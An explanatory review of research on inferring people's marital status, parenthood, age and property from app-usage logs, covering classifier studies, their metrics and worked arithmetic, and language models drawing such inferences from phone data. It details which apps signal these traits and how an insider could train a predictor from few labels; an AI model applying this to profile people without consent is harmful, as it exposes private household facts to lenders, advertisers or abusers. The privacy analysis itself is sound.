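# Inferring marital status, parenthood and property from app-usage logs, by classifiers and by AI assistants

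## What app-usage logs contain and how inference from them is measured

A smartphone records which apps its owner has installed, which ones the owner opens, when, and for how long. Anyone with these records can try to work out the owner's *traits*, such as whether the owner is married, has children or owns a home. An *inference* is a conclusion about a trait that the data do not state. Researchers have mostly drawn these inferences with *classifiers*, statistical models trained on data from people whose traits are known to output a probability for one fixed trait. Language models, which are trained to predict text, can attempt the same task when somebody asks them in words. Companies now build *assistants* on language models and give them access to users' data and devices, so it matters whether an assistant would make these inferences without being asked.

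Take an invented log of one weekday on one phone:

| Opened | App | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | Baby monitor | 4 |
| 07:38 | School messages | 2 |
| 08:05 | Navigation | 31 |
| 12:40 | Supermarket delivery | 6 |
| 17:52 | Home thermostat | 1 |
| 20:45 | Mortgage lender | 3 |
| 20:49 | Shared calendar | 2 |
| 22:10 | Television streaming | 48 |

A stranger would probably guess that this person has at least two children, one in a cot and one at school, lives with a partner, and has bought a home. Any of these guesses could be wrong. A nanny might also use the baby monitor app and read the school's messages, although 06:12 is early for a nanny who lives elsewhere. The shared calendar could belong to housemates, and the person could have the mortgage lender's app because they applied for a loan they never got. A month of logs would resolve only some of these doubts.

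### Installed-app lists, usage logs and screenshots

The least detailed record is the *installed-app list*, the names of the apps on a device at one moment. It can show that a phone has a baby-monitor app and a mortgage lender's app, but not whether the owner opened either in the past year, and people often keep apps long after they stop needing them. Malmi and Weber (2016), in *You Are What Apps You Use*, had a slightly more informative record. It listed the apps that each of 3,760 Android users in the United States had used at least once in a month, about 83 per person on average. They expected this to closely resemble the installed-app list, except for apps that people hardly ever open. A meter had tracked app use, but the classifier's input was only a yes or no for each app, with no times or durations.

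A *usage log* records which apps a person opened, when and for how long. Android's operating system keeps one. Android Developers' *UsageStats*, a page of Google's documentation for programmers, lists the data kept for each app, including its package name (an identifier), the time of last use and the total time in the foreground in milliseconds. According to Android Developers' *UsageStatsManager*, the system totals usage by day, week, month and year, and keeps individual events for only a few days. An app that reads the log once therefore gets mostly totals, but one that reads it every day can build up the full sequence of events.

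iPhones do not let outside apps collect this information passively. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, got round the restriction with one sec, an app that people install to curb their own phone use. Participants set up automations on their phones that alerted one sec whenever they opened certain other apps. Each event carried a time and an app's name, and where one sec also recorded the closing, the researchers worked out the duration by subtraction. The resulting logs cover only the apps that participants had linked, mostly distracting ones. A mortgage lender's app would hardly ever appear in them, so two data sets that both go by the name of usage log can differ a good deal in what they could reveal about a household.

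The times recorded in a log can show differences between groups that total use hides. In 4,571,252 events from 1,972 people, Schmitt and colleagues found that groups differed more in when they used their phones during the day than in how much they used them. Teenagers' use, for instance, followed the school timetable. The researchers also tried to match unlabelled traces to the people who produced them. Their first guess was right for 15–22% of participants, whereas random guessing among a few hundred people would be right less than 1% of the time. This result measures how well usage identifies a person, and a habit can be unique to someone without carrying any information about whether they are married.

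The richest record is the screenshot stream. Stanford Medicine's *Up next the human screenome project* (2020) describes software, written by Stanford researchers, that takes a screenshot every five seconds while the device is on, with the owner's consent. *Screenomics* drew on more than 500,000 screenshots from four teenagers over one to three months. Brinberg, Ram and colleagues, in *The idiosyncrasies of everyday digital lives*, preferred screenshots to app logs because studies that use logs tend to reduce people's experience to averages over broad categories of content. The group's newer research platform can collect more than 20 types of data at once, including what people look at, for how long and what they do next, according to Stanford University's *What your phone knows could help scientists understand your health* (2026).

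Screenshots add the content displayed in an app. The invented log records three minutes in a mortgage lender's app at 20:45. A screenshot from those minutes might show the loan balance, the address of the house and both borrowers' names, leaving little to infer. Results based on screenshots therefore cannot substitute for results based on usage logs.

### Why the data are incidental

Android uses the app-usage log to manage apps, and the log was not designed to describe the phone's owner. According to Android Developers, the system sorts apps into five priority buckets by how recently and how often the owner uses them, and limits the resources available to each app accordingly. On some phones, a preloaded app uses machine learning to estimate how likely the owner is to open each app, so the phone may already be making predictions about app use from the log. Telephone companies similarly keep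 call records for billing, but researchers have used those records to map how rich or poor different areas are.

App-usage logs exist for other purposes, so any information they contain about marriage or children is incidental. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, write that phones "can easily be repurposed" to collect extensive records of behaviour. But the logs are poorly suited to inferring marriage or parenthood. They have no field for marital status, and they do not show whether the owner or a child who borrowed the phone was using it. A gap in the log may mean that the owner was asleep or that the logging failed.

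### Stated and inferred traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) distinguishes the data that a system records from the information that someone can statistically predict from them. A usage log shows that somebody opened an app at a certain time, but household traits are almost never recorded in it and have to be inferred.

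Other data on the same phone come closer than app-usage logs to stating traits, which can make it harder to distinguish what is recorded from what is inferred. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) gives examples of inferences that a language model drew from people's calendars and photos. One calendar entry contained a person's name followed by the word "Ultrasound". The entry records an appointment, but the model inferred that it had to do with a pregnancy, and whose pregnancy it might be is a further inference. The participant summed up the model's conclusion as "my sister in law is pregnant". From a prenatal-care web page and an ultrasound picture among a user's photos, the model concluded that the user might be preparing for a new addition to the family. A model can be right about a pregnancy but wrong about the parent, and that error matters most to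 anyone who wants to know whether this user has children.

Software can infer marital status, parenthood and property ownership for millions of people without their consent and without their noticing, as Kosinski and colleagues point out. Neighbours know some of these facts too, and in many countries anyone can look up who owns a house. But a neighbour knows only a few households and has no particular use for the information, while whoever runs the software may have a financial interest in it. In a hypothetical example from January 2025, staff of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, described a shop's website that profiles a customer as a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Property is a rough guide to wealth, which interests both lenders and fraudsters. Revealing marital status can endanger someone who has just left a spouse, and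 US law forbids lenders to reject applicants for being married or single.

People may also want to choose when others find out. Kosinski and colleagues cite a large American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them matching offers. They note that such offers could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that would not accept it, or suggest a pregnancy where there was none, which can do as much damage.

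### How to measure whether an inference is any good

The obvious measure is *accuracy*, the share of people for whom the model gives the right answer. It should be compared with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. This baseline depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait. If 30 of every 100 people in a sample have children, the base rate is 30%, and a program that ignores the log and always answers "no children" is 70% accurate. A classifier with 72% accuracy has learned almost nothing in this sample, but the same accuracy would be respectable in a sample where half the people are parents.

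The reliability of a positive answer about one person also depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of home owners and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people of whom half own a home, it flags 400 owners and 100 others, so four in five flags are correct. Among 1,000 students of whom 10% own a home, the same classifier flags 80 owners and 180 others, so most of its flags are wrong.

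*AUC* (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") gets rid of the dependence on the base rate by asking only about order. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say a classifier scores five people on how likely they are to be married. The two who are married get 0.9 and 0.4. The three who are not get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a married person with an unmarried one:

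- The person with 0.9 outranks all three unmarried people, which makes three pairs in the right order.
- The person with 0.4 outranks those with 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one with 0.6, which makes two more.

The classifier ranks these people well, with five of the six pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But 0.5 is a bad cut-off for this group. If we call everyone above it married, the classifier is right about only three of the five people, or 60%, which is the same as the majority baseline.

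AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are believable. If all five scores are halved, the AUC stays at 0.83, but the average score falls to 0.24 in a group where 40% are married. The halved scores lack *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of all the people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being married, about 70 in 100 are married. Calibration is not needed to pick the likeliest thousand parents out of a million customers, but it is needed to decide how to treat one person.

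Accuracy and AUC are easy to confuse when comparing papers. Malmi and Weber report an accuracy of 82.3% and an AUC of 0.901 for the same predictions of gender from people's apps. They balanced their samples so that each answer was right for half the people, which sets the majority baseline at 50% for every trait and makes the traits comparable. Accuracy could be different in a real population, where the two groups are rarely equal in size. Kosinski and colleagues write that their model classified Christians and Muslims correctly "in 82% of cases", but the figure is an AUC of 0.82. Because 90% of the people in their sample were Christian, always answering "Christian" would have been 90% accurate, with an AUC of 0.5.

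### Where the research came from

Kosinski and colleagues made this kind of inference widely known with a study of Facebook Likes rather than app logs. They collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person, along with their profiles and answers to various tests. They compressed the 55,814 different Likes into 100 summary variables, trained simple regression models on these, and tested each model on people left out of its training. The relationship-status data covered 46,027 people, 49% of them single. The researchers report the result only as part of a range, an AUC between 0.65 and 0.73, that also covers drinking, smoking and drug use. They suggest that relationship status was relatively hard to predict because it changes over time. "In a relationship" is also a looser category than "married". Few of the useful Likes revealed a trait directly. For example, fewer than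 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular Likes that were each slightly informative. Liking a page is a deliberate and, at the time, usually public act, unlike opening a banking app. Many similar studies followed, and Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, counted 327 by October 2018, with gender, age, location and politics among the most popular targets.

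Seven years after the Facebook study, Stachl and colleagues tried to predict personality from phone use. For 30 days an app logged what 624 volunteers, on average just under 24 years old, did with their Android phones. It recorded 25,347,089 events, such as calls, app starts, screen unlocks, songs, locations and battery charging, but no names or message contents. From these the researchers computed thousands of variables and tried to predict each person's scores on a personality questionnaire. Of the five broad dimensions, they predicted extraversion best, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual scores (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), which leaves most of the difference between people unexplained. They could not predict agreeableness at all. App use was the second most informative kind of behaviour, after calls and messages. Some clues were ones few people would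 think to hide, such as how full the battery was when the owner unplugged the phone, which helped to predict love of order. The study did not try to predict marriage, children or property. Researchers still use the same logging app, for example in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*. Stachl and colleagues thought their figures conservative and expected better ones from anyone who could also read the content of messages, photos and screens.

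## How a classifier predicts marriage from a list of apps

Four years before Stachl and colleagues' study, Malmi and Weber predicted marriage, parenthood, gender, age, race and household income from much simpler data. Their method is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The data and the labels

Verto Analytics, a media-measurement company where Malmi worked part-time, supplied the data. It had recruited a panel of Americans, aiming for a representative sample of the population, and paid the members to install its meter. The data amount to a table with a row for each of 3,760 Android users and a column for each of 8,840 apps. A cell contains a 1 if the person used the app that month and a 0 if not. Here are two invented rows:

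| Person | Zillow | Walmart | ClassDojo | Snapchat | 8,836 more apps | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | no |

Because people used only about 83 apps each, more than 99% of the cells are zeros. The table leaves out apps with fewer than ten users, since an unusual app could have identified somebody.

The last column is the label, the known answer the classifier learns from. Malmi and Weber reduced every trait to two groups, for example people with no children and people with at least one. For marriage the groups were "married" and "single", and Malmi and Weber do not explain where they put people who were divorced, widowed or living with a partner. To balance the groups, they removed people from the larger one.

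### Logistic regression

For each trait Malmi and Weber trained a *logistic regression*. This type of classifier has a number for each app, the app's *weight*. It adds up the weights of the apps that a person used and converts the total into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the general formula, which for 8,840 apps is:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈₈₄₀x₈₈₄₀

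p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- x₁ is 1 if the person used the first app and 0 if not, x₂ is the same for the second app, and so on.
- w₁ is the weight of the first app. A positive weight is evidence that the person is married, a negative one is evidence that they are single, and a weight near zero means that the app makes little difference.
- b is the *intercept*, a constant that the classifier adds to everyone's total. Somebody who used none of the apps would have a total of exactly b.
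- z is the total, which can be any positive or negative number.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- p is the probability that the person is married, according to the model.

The second line of the formula converts the total, z, into a probability, p, between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 50%, a total of 2 becomes 88%, and a total of −2 becomes 12%. The classifier predicts "married" if p is above 50%, which happens whenever z is positive.

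If someone is 80% likely to be married, the odds are 4 to 1. Using an app with weight w multiplies the odds by e^w, so a weight of 0.69 doubles them and a weight of −0.69 halves them. An app the person did not use adds nothing to the total, so it does not change the odds.

During training, the software adjusts the weights until the model gives high probabilities to married people in the training data and low ones to single people. But this table has more apps than people, so the software could fit the training data almost perfectly by exploiting coincidences. For example, all eleven users of some obscure game might happen to be married. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, so that an app gets a large weight only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Malmi and Weber used the free software library scikit-learn, which applies such a penalty by default, according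 to its *LogisticRegression* documentation. They do not mention changing the setting.

Malmi and Weber tested each model on people left out of its training, using *ten-fold cross-validation*. They divided the people into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They also tried support vector machines and random forests, two more elaborate types of classifier, but these were slower and less accurate.

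### What Malmi and Weber found

| Trait | Groups | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | male / female | 82.3% | 0.901 |
| Age | 18–32 / 33–100 | 77.1% | 0.850 |
| Race | white / non-white | 72.7% | 0.801 |
| Marriage | married / single | 72.5% | 0.792 |
| Children | none / at least one | 63.5% | 0.688 |
| Household income | up to $40,000 / more | 60.3% | 0.645 |

The classifier was right about marriage nearly three times in four, against a majority baseline of 50%. It was worse at parenthood, getting more than a third of its answers wrong. The comparison of earlier work in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) lists the same score for predicting marital status from phone call logs and no other score for parenthood.

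Malmi and Weber did not ask whether people owned their homes. Of the traits they studied, household income is the closest to property, and it was the hardest to predict. The table of results divides households at $40,000, but the table of apps that predict income labels the groups "≥ $50K" and "≤ $40K". If the second version is right, the researchers left out households between the two figures, which should have made the task slightly easier. The discrepancy could also be a misprint, or the two tables could describe different models.

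An average accuracy can hide large differences between people. Malmi and Weber report predicting gender with 97% accuracy for half of the users. Accuracy across all users was 82.3%, so it must have been about 68% for the other half. They give no such breakdown for marriage, but accuracy probably varies there too, because some lists contain several dating apps while others contain little except email, maps and a torch.

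### A worked example

The paper is only four pages long, and for each of four traits it prints the weights of just 16 apps, the eight strongest on each side. Marriage is one of the four and parenthood is not. These are some of the apps for marriage:

| App | What it is for | Weight | Users | Share of users who were married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | homes for sale and rent | 0.55 | 200 | 67% |
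| Walmart | shopping | 0.44 | 622 | 67% |
| ClassDojo | messages between teachers and parents | 0.40 | 63 | 80% |
| OkCupid | dating | −0.66 | 69 | 2% |
| Tinder | dating | −0.73 | 219 | 15% |
| Snapchat | messaging | −0.89 | 810 | 30% |

For someone who uses only Zillow, Walmart and ClassDojo, the weights add up to 0.55 + 0.44 + 0.40 = 1.39. Malmi and Weber did not publish the intercept, so this example assumes it is zero. The formula then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)), or about 80%, that the person is married. If the person also used Snapchat, the total would fall to 1.39 − 0.89 = 0.50 and the probability to about 62%, so the classifier would still predict "married".

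This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The true intercept may not be close to zero, and a real person in the study used about 80 other apps, whose weights could easily outweigh these four. *The Washington Post* made a quiz from the paper that guessed readers' age and income from their apps. Malmi liked the idea but warned against expecting accurate results, because the paper reports only a few of the numbers.

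The 80% also depends on half the group being married, as in the balanced sample. In a group where only one person in ten is married, the odds before looking at any apps are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 9, or about a 31% chance of being married, so someone with the same three apps would probably be single. This assumes that the apps are equally good evidence in both groups, which might not be true. Anyone using such a classifier on students, for example, would first have to correct the intercept.

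### What the weights mean

ClassDojo has a smaller weight than Zillow, even though 80% of its users were married, compared with 67% of Zillow's. One reason is that ClassDojo had just 63 users, so its weight could improve the fit for only a few people, and a penalty on large weights would keep it small. The other reason is that many ClassDojo users are parents of schoolchildren, who may well use other apps associated with marriage, and the model can divide the weight among all of these apps.

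The overlap greatly affects the estimate when evidence is combined. Taken separately, the shares in the table give odds of about 2 to 1 each for Zillow and Walmart and 4 to 1 for ClassDojo. Multiplying these gives 16 to 1, or 94%, instead of the 80% that the published weights gave. The higher figure would be right only if each app provided independent evidence. Logistic regression learns all the weights together, so correlated clues do not "double count" (O'Connor, 2020, lecture slides *Logistic Regression Classifiers*).

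A weight measures what an app adds to the prediction given the other apps, so an app can strongly indicate marital status on its own and still have only a moderate weight. For example, 98% of the 69 OkCupid users were single, but OkCupid's weight is smaller in magnitude than Snapchat's.

Snapchat has no obvious connection with being single, but it is probably a *proxy* for age, meaning a feature that stands in for a trait because the two tend to occur together. In the sample for predicting age, 78% of Snapchat's users were between 18 and 32, and it had the largest weight of any app that the paper lists for that trait. Younger people are less often married, so a classifier can often predict marriage from signs of age. It would tend to be wrong about a married 24-year-old who uses Snapchat every day. Malmi and Weber note that the traits are probably not independent and suggest that predicting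 them together could improve the results. They did not test how well their classifier could separate married from single people of the same age, so it is hard to tell how much of the 72.5% depends on signs of marriage itself.

Zillow is also a proxy. Couples may look for a home when they marry or expect a child, but people can also use the app to find rentals or browse houses they don't intend to buy. Its weight reflects how the app relates to marriage in this sample and doesn't measure home ownership.

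These weights reflect correlations, not causes. LinkedIn was one of the strongest signs of a high income, and Malmi's wife joked that people should have it on their phones when they negotiate their salary. Installing it would raise the classifier's estimate of their income but wouldn't affect what they earn.

### Why many weak clues work better than one

Most of the apps in the table above are weak evidence on their own. Two thirds of Walmart's users were married, compared with half of the whole sample, so guessing that a Walmart user is married would be wrong a third of the time. Combining several apps can make the guess more accurate, because errors from different apps can cancel out.

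If a guess based on any one app were right 60% of the time, and the apps' errors were unrelated, the majority verdict of 11 apps would be right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 apps about 98% of the time. Malmi and Weber used 8,840 apps but reached only 72.5% accuracy for marriage, partly because real apps' errors are related and partly because most people do not use most apps. If someone who married young has ten apps popular with people in their twenties, all ten will mislead the classifier in the same way.

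Some strong clues are rare, so it helps to keep apps that few people use. Malmi and Weber tested this only for gender. When they kept just the 125 apps that at least 10% of users had, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.6%. For marriage, the same rule would remove any app used by fewer than 376 of the 3,760 people. Walmart and Snapchat would stay, but Zillow, ClassDojo and every dating app in the table would probably go. The researchers did not measure how much this would lower accuracy.

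Replacing the apps with broader categories also loses information. When the researchers instead counted how many apps each person had in each of 48 categories from Google's app store, accuracy for gender dropped to 74.6%. *Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!* (Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2015) notes that the "Lifestyle" category can include property, religion, cookery and beauty care, so an app for finding a house and an app for reading scripture would be counted as the same thing.

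Malmi and Weber then derived groups from the data using truncated singular value decomposition, a technique that compresses the table by finding apps that tend to occur on the same phones. With 48 of these summary variables, accuracy was 76.9%, better than with Google's 48 categories. With 500, it rose to 81.8%, almost as high as with the full list. So most of the information about gender fits into far fewer than 8,840 numbers, but no summary they tried improved on the raw list.

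### More people and longer lists

Rare apps are useful only if the training data include enough of their users. ClassDojo had 63 users in a sample of at most 3,760. A random 100 people from that sample would include about two of them, and if both were single, the classifier would wrongly associate the app with being single. With 2,300 people, it would have about 40 users to learn from. When Malmi and Weber increased the training set from 100 people to 2,300, accuracy in predicting gender rose by more than ten percentage points. Predictions of marriage would probably improve too, though they did not test this, and a company with millions of users could train on many more people than they had.

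Accuracy also depends on how many apps a person uses. Averaged over all six traits, it was about ten points higher for people who used around 100 apps than for those who used around 20, as expected if each app adds a little evidence. But accuracy began to fall beyond 100 apps, and the traits of people who used more than 150 were harder to predict than those of people who used between 50 and 150. If longer lists were no harder, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

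They found this surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that the data are yes-or-no, so an app that somebody opened once and deleted counts as much as one they open every morning. People who try hundreds of apps may have many that reveal little about them. Another possible reason is that a very long list may belong to a phone shared by a family. A third is that people with so many apps are unusual, so the training data included few people like them. A usage log with times and durations would help to separate the first explanation from the others, because it would show which apps the owner hardly used.

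Malmi and Weber conclude that using a lot of apps "actually increases privacy". This goes further than their evidence, which compares different people. It does not show that a person who installed another hundred apps would become harder to predict, and some of the new apps might make that person easier to predict.

### An earlier method that looks for telltale apps

Two years before Malmi and Weber, Seneviratne and colleagues (2014) tried a more direct approach in *Predicting User Traits from a Snapshot of Apps Installed on a Smartphone*. They trained classifiers to label apps rather than people, using each app's store description to predict whether it was relevant to a group such as parents. They then checked whether a person had any of the relevant apps, which required only counting.

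To test the method, the researchers recruited volunteers and paid workers to install an app called Apptronomy, which uploaded their list of installed apps, and to fill in a questionnaire. They had answers about relationship status from 195 people and about parenthood, defined as having a child under ten, from 229. They report *precision*, the share of people flagged by the method who had the trait, and *recall*, the share of people with the trait whom the method flagged.

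| Matching apps required | Single: precision | Single: recall | Parent: precision | Parent: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 70% | 26% | 53% | 26% |
| At least two | 100% | 10% | 78% | 10% |
| At least three | 100% | 2% | 100% | 7% |

The perfect precision rests on very few people. Even if all 195 had been single, 10% of them would be only about 20. Low recall is the bigger weakness. Even with the loosest rule, the method missed about three quarters of the single people and three quarters of the parents. It can't identify someone as single if they have no dating app, or as a parent if they have no apps for children.

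Parenthood was predicted least accurately here, as it was in Malmi and Weber's study among household traits other than income. Seneviratne and colleagues blame games that the store labels as children's games but that adults also like to play, which were hard to spot from their descriptions or reviews. A classifier trained on data about people can handle such a game better, because it will give the game little weight if many childless adults play it. It can also learn from apps like Walmart's, whose description has nothing to do with marriage.

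The older method, by contrast, needs people's marital status and number of children only to check the results. Its inventors write that they could extend it to other traits by hand-picking a few related apps. In principle, someone could look for home owners this way using mortgage and home-insurance apps, without first surveying any owners. A language model given app names could work similarly, by inferring traits from what each app is for.

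No app indicates gender as clearly as a dating app indicates that someone is single, so Seneviratne and colleagues trained their gender classifiers on data from 218 participants. They used the categories of each person's apps, the most gender-specific popular apps and the words in the app descriptions. The number of apps and their prices were uninformative on their own, with an AUC of about 0.5. The best combination of features was about 70% accurate. Malmi and Weber averaged 68% accuracy, give or take five points, on random samples of the same size, using only a one or zero for each app and no descriptions.

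## How well marriage, parenthood, property and age can be recovered

Malmi and Weber predicted traits from whether people had used each app during a month. Two larger studies also counted how often people opened each app, and one of them covered property.

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, paid 7,633 Americans for a month of their data. Of these, 5,008 shared the names of the websites they visited on a computer. The other 2,625 installed a phone app that logged which apps were open, when and for how long, along with the sites they visited in the phone's built-in browser. The phone data are a true usage log, but the classifier used only counts of how often each person opened each app. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees. For traits with more than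 two answers, the researchers calculated an AUC for each answer against all the others, then averaged them, weighting common answers more heavily.

| Trait | AUC, phone apps | AUC, phone browsing | AUC, computer browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Age (six groups) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Marital status (four groups) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Wealth (six groups) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
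| Income (eight groups) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In *I Can Tell Your Secrets* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues studied Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 1.3 billion users. Inside Alipay, people use smaller programs called mini-apps to order food, pay bills or hire a bicycle. For each of 219,826 volunteers, the researchers had a list of up to 200 recently used mini-apps, with each one's category and how many times the person had opened it in the past 30 days. They also had a record of the buttons the person pressed during 100 seconds of use. These data are narrower than a phone's usage log because they cover only Alipay, but they include button presses, which a usage log does not.

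The volunteers reported their own traits, and the researchers dropped anyone whose answers did not match Alipay's records. They then trained a neural network on only 200 people, to show that a dishonest employee could train one with a few hundred labels from a leaked database. They used another 200 people to calibrate the network and tested it on the rest.

The network outputs a prediction only when its top probability is at least 90%, and otherwise returns "unknown", so calibration matters. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Cai and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. For example, raw scores of 3 for "married" and 0 for "unmarried" give a 95% chance of being married. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the chance falls to 82%. The researchers chose the temperature that made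 the probabilities best fit the second group of 200 people.

| Trait | Commonest answer | Samples with a confident answer | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | married, 69.7% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
| Parenthood | has children, 53.6% | 25.8% | 91.3% |
| Property | owns none, 51.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | owns none, 79.0% | 14.7% | 91.9% |
| Age (four groups) | 18 to 39, 38.0% | 23.9% | 98.6% |

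The network's confident answers are impressive, but they cover a minority of people. When it had to answer for everyone, its accuracy averaged 65.2% across these five traits, gender and the size of the person's city. Cai and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which would average 44%. Always guessing the most common answer would average 55%, calculated from the shares they publish, and the network did ten points better than that. On the samples where it was not confident, its accuracy must have been about 59%. The list of mini-apps alone gave 61.1%, while the button presses alone gave 54.4%, no better than always guessing the most common answer.

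### Marriage

Kalimeri and colleagues' AUC of 0.64 for marital status is much lower than the 0.792 that Malmi and Weber reported, even though both studies used a month of app data from paid American volunteers. The main reason is unlikely to be that Kalimeri and colleagues used four answers (single, married, divorced and living together), although people who live with a partner probably use much the same apps as married people. When the researchers combined the answers into two groups, the AUC was still only 0.65.

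Age is a more likely explanation. Only a third of Kalimeri and colleagues' phone users were under 35, whereas Malmi and Weber divided their younger and older groups at 32, which suggests their sample was younger. Signs of youth such as Snapchat use help to tell a single 22-year-old from a married 45-year-old, but not a divorced 50-year-old from a married one.

Age also complicates the results from Alipay, because 17.5% of the volunteers were under 18. If none of them were married, they made up more than half of the unmarried people in the data. They are also easy to identify, since Chinese regulations restrict their access to financial services and they pressed the payment button an average of 0.2 times per recording, compared with 1.4 times for everyone else. Some of the network's success in predicting marriage may therefore come from recognising children. On the same assumption, about 84%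 of the adults were married, so guessing "married" for every adult would be a difficult baseline to beat. Cai and colleagues do not report accuracy for adults alone.

Among the people the network classified confidently, married people opened mini-apps for education, the home, finance and medicine about six times as often as unmarried people, while unmarried people opened dating and social mini-apps 82 times as often as married people. The differences in the whole population must be smaller, because these figures leave out the people the network was unsure about. For example, it would probably have labelled a married person who never uses Alipay for anything domestic as "unknown".

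### Parenthood

In Kalimeri and colleagues' study, parenthood was easier to predict from apps than marital status, the reverse of what Malmi and Weber found. The AUC for parenthood was 0.72, slightly higher than Malmi and Weber's 0.688. When the phone's browsing history was added, the AUC fell to 0.69, a difference smaller than the typical variation between test groups.

The two studies agree better on parenthood than on marriage, but it is unclear what their classifiers detected. Both counted anyone with children as a parent, even if the children had left home twenty years earlier. Two thirds of Kalimeri and colleagues' full sample were parents, and more than 40% were 55 or over. Few of the older parents would have had a baby monitor or school-messaging app, so a classifier would have had to recognise many of them by other signs, including signs of age. Seneviratne and colleagues counted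 only people with a child under ten, which is closer to what an advertiser or a burglar would want to know. A classifier that scores well on one definition may not score well on the other.

On Alipay, the network made high-confidence predictions about parenthood for a quarter of the samples, more than for any other trait, and 91.3% of these predictions were right. Parents opened mini-apps for education, parenting and books ten times as often as people without children. They also pressed 18% fewer buttons. Cai and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it may be another effect of age, since the oldest users pressed the fewest buttons.

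### Age

Age is easier to predict than the household traits, but the scores depend heavily on how many age groups the researchers use. Kalimeri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 with six groups. To compare their method with Malmi and Weber's, they retrained it with two groups, under 49 and over 49, and the AUC rose to 0.86, compared with Malmi and Weber's 0.850.

On Alipay, the way people handled the phone gave some indication of their age. Users over 65 pressed fewer buttons per recording than the other groups (17.8, compared with 31.5) but pressed the Back button more often (3.5 times, compared with 2.3), which the researchers attribute to choosing the wrong button by mistake. A usage log would not contain these button presses, but it would show something like the researchers' other finding, that the youngest and oldest people used fewer kinds of mini-app.

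A classifier given only a person's age could predict marriage, parenthood and home ownership fairly well, and none of these studies tested whether its own classifier does better. So it is unclear how much more app data reveal about the household of someone whose age is already known, as it often is to a bank or phone company.

### Property

"Property" can mean a home, a car, savings or a high income, and each is a different inference. A homeowner with a large mortgage may have much less wealth than a well-paid tenant.

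**Homes.** Neither Kalimeri and colleagues nor Malmi and Weber list home ownership among their traits. Cai and colleagues had property labels, which they confirmed against the property registered in each person's name. They found that use of a mini-app for paying utility bills was a strong clue, since owners had opened it 2.6 times on average and people without property 0.1 times. People without property had opened each of three mini-apps that list homes to rent between 1.1 and 1.6 times on average, and owners 0.0 times.

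With these clues, the network's confident predictions were right 99% of the time, but they covered only one sample in twenty. Part of the difficulty may be that the person who pays a home's bills doesn't always own it. Many tenants pay for their own electricity. In a couple, one person may own the flat while the other pays the bills, and a classifier that relied on the bills would get both of them wrong. Few non-owners are looking for a home to rent, since most tenants are not about to move and many young adults live with their parents.

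Only 5.8% of Alipay's users tell the company whether they own property, which gives its staff a reason to infer it. Cai and colleagues suggest that employees in a loan department, who are not allowed to see sensitive records, could do so from mini-app histories that the company does not treat as sensitive. The study did not test phone-wide usage logs, which might include a mortgage lender's app that Alipay's records would miss. Nobody seems to have published a test of home ownership on such logs.

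Only 21% of the Alipay volunteers owned a vehicle, so always answering "no" would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the confident answers. Owners opened each of three petrol companies' mini-apps an average of 2.3 to 3.1 times, and non-owners almost never did. Non-owners opened a bicycle-sharing mini-app 12.5 times, compared with 2.6 times for owners. Car ownership leaves more traces in the logs than home ownership does, because drivers have to buy fuel regularly and people without cars have to travel some other way.

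**Savings and debt.** Kalimeri and colleagues divided wealth into six bands, from under $50,000 to over $1 million. Predictions from app use had an AUC of 0.61, and those from computer browsing had 0.66. With only two groups, the AUC rose to 0.71. Among the best signs were the app of the stockbroker Ameritrade for wealth over $1 million, and YouTube, Instagram, Pinterest and Snapchat for wealth under $50,000. The Ameritrade app is direct evidence of investments, while the others probably predict low wealth because their users tend to be young. None of these researchers tried to predict debt.

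Income was again the hardest of these traits to predict. Kalimeri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60 with eight income groups and 0.70 with two.

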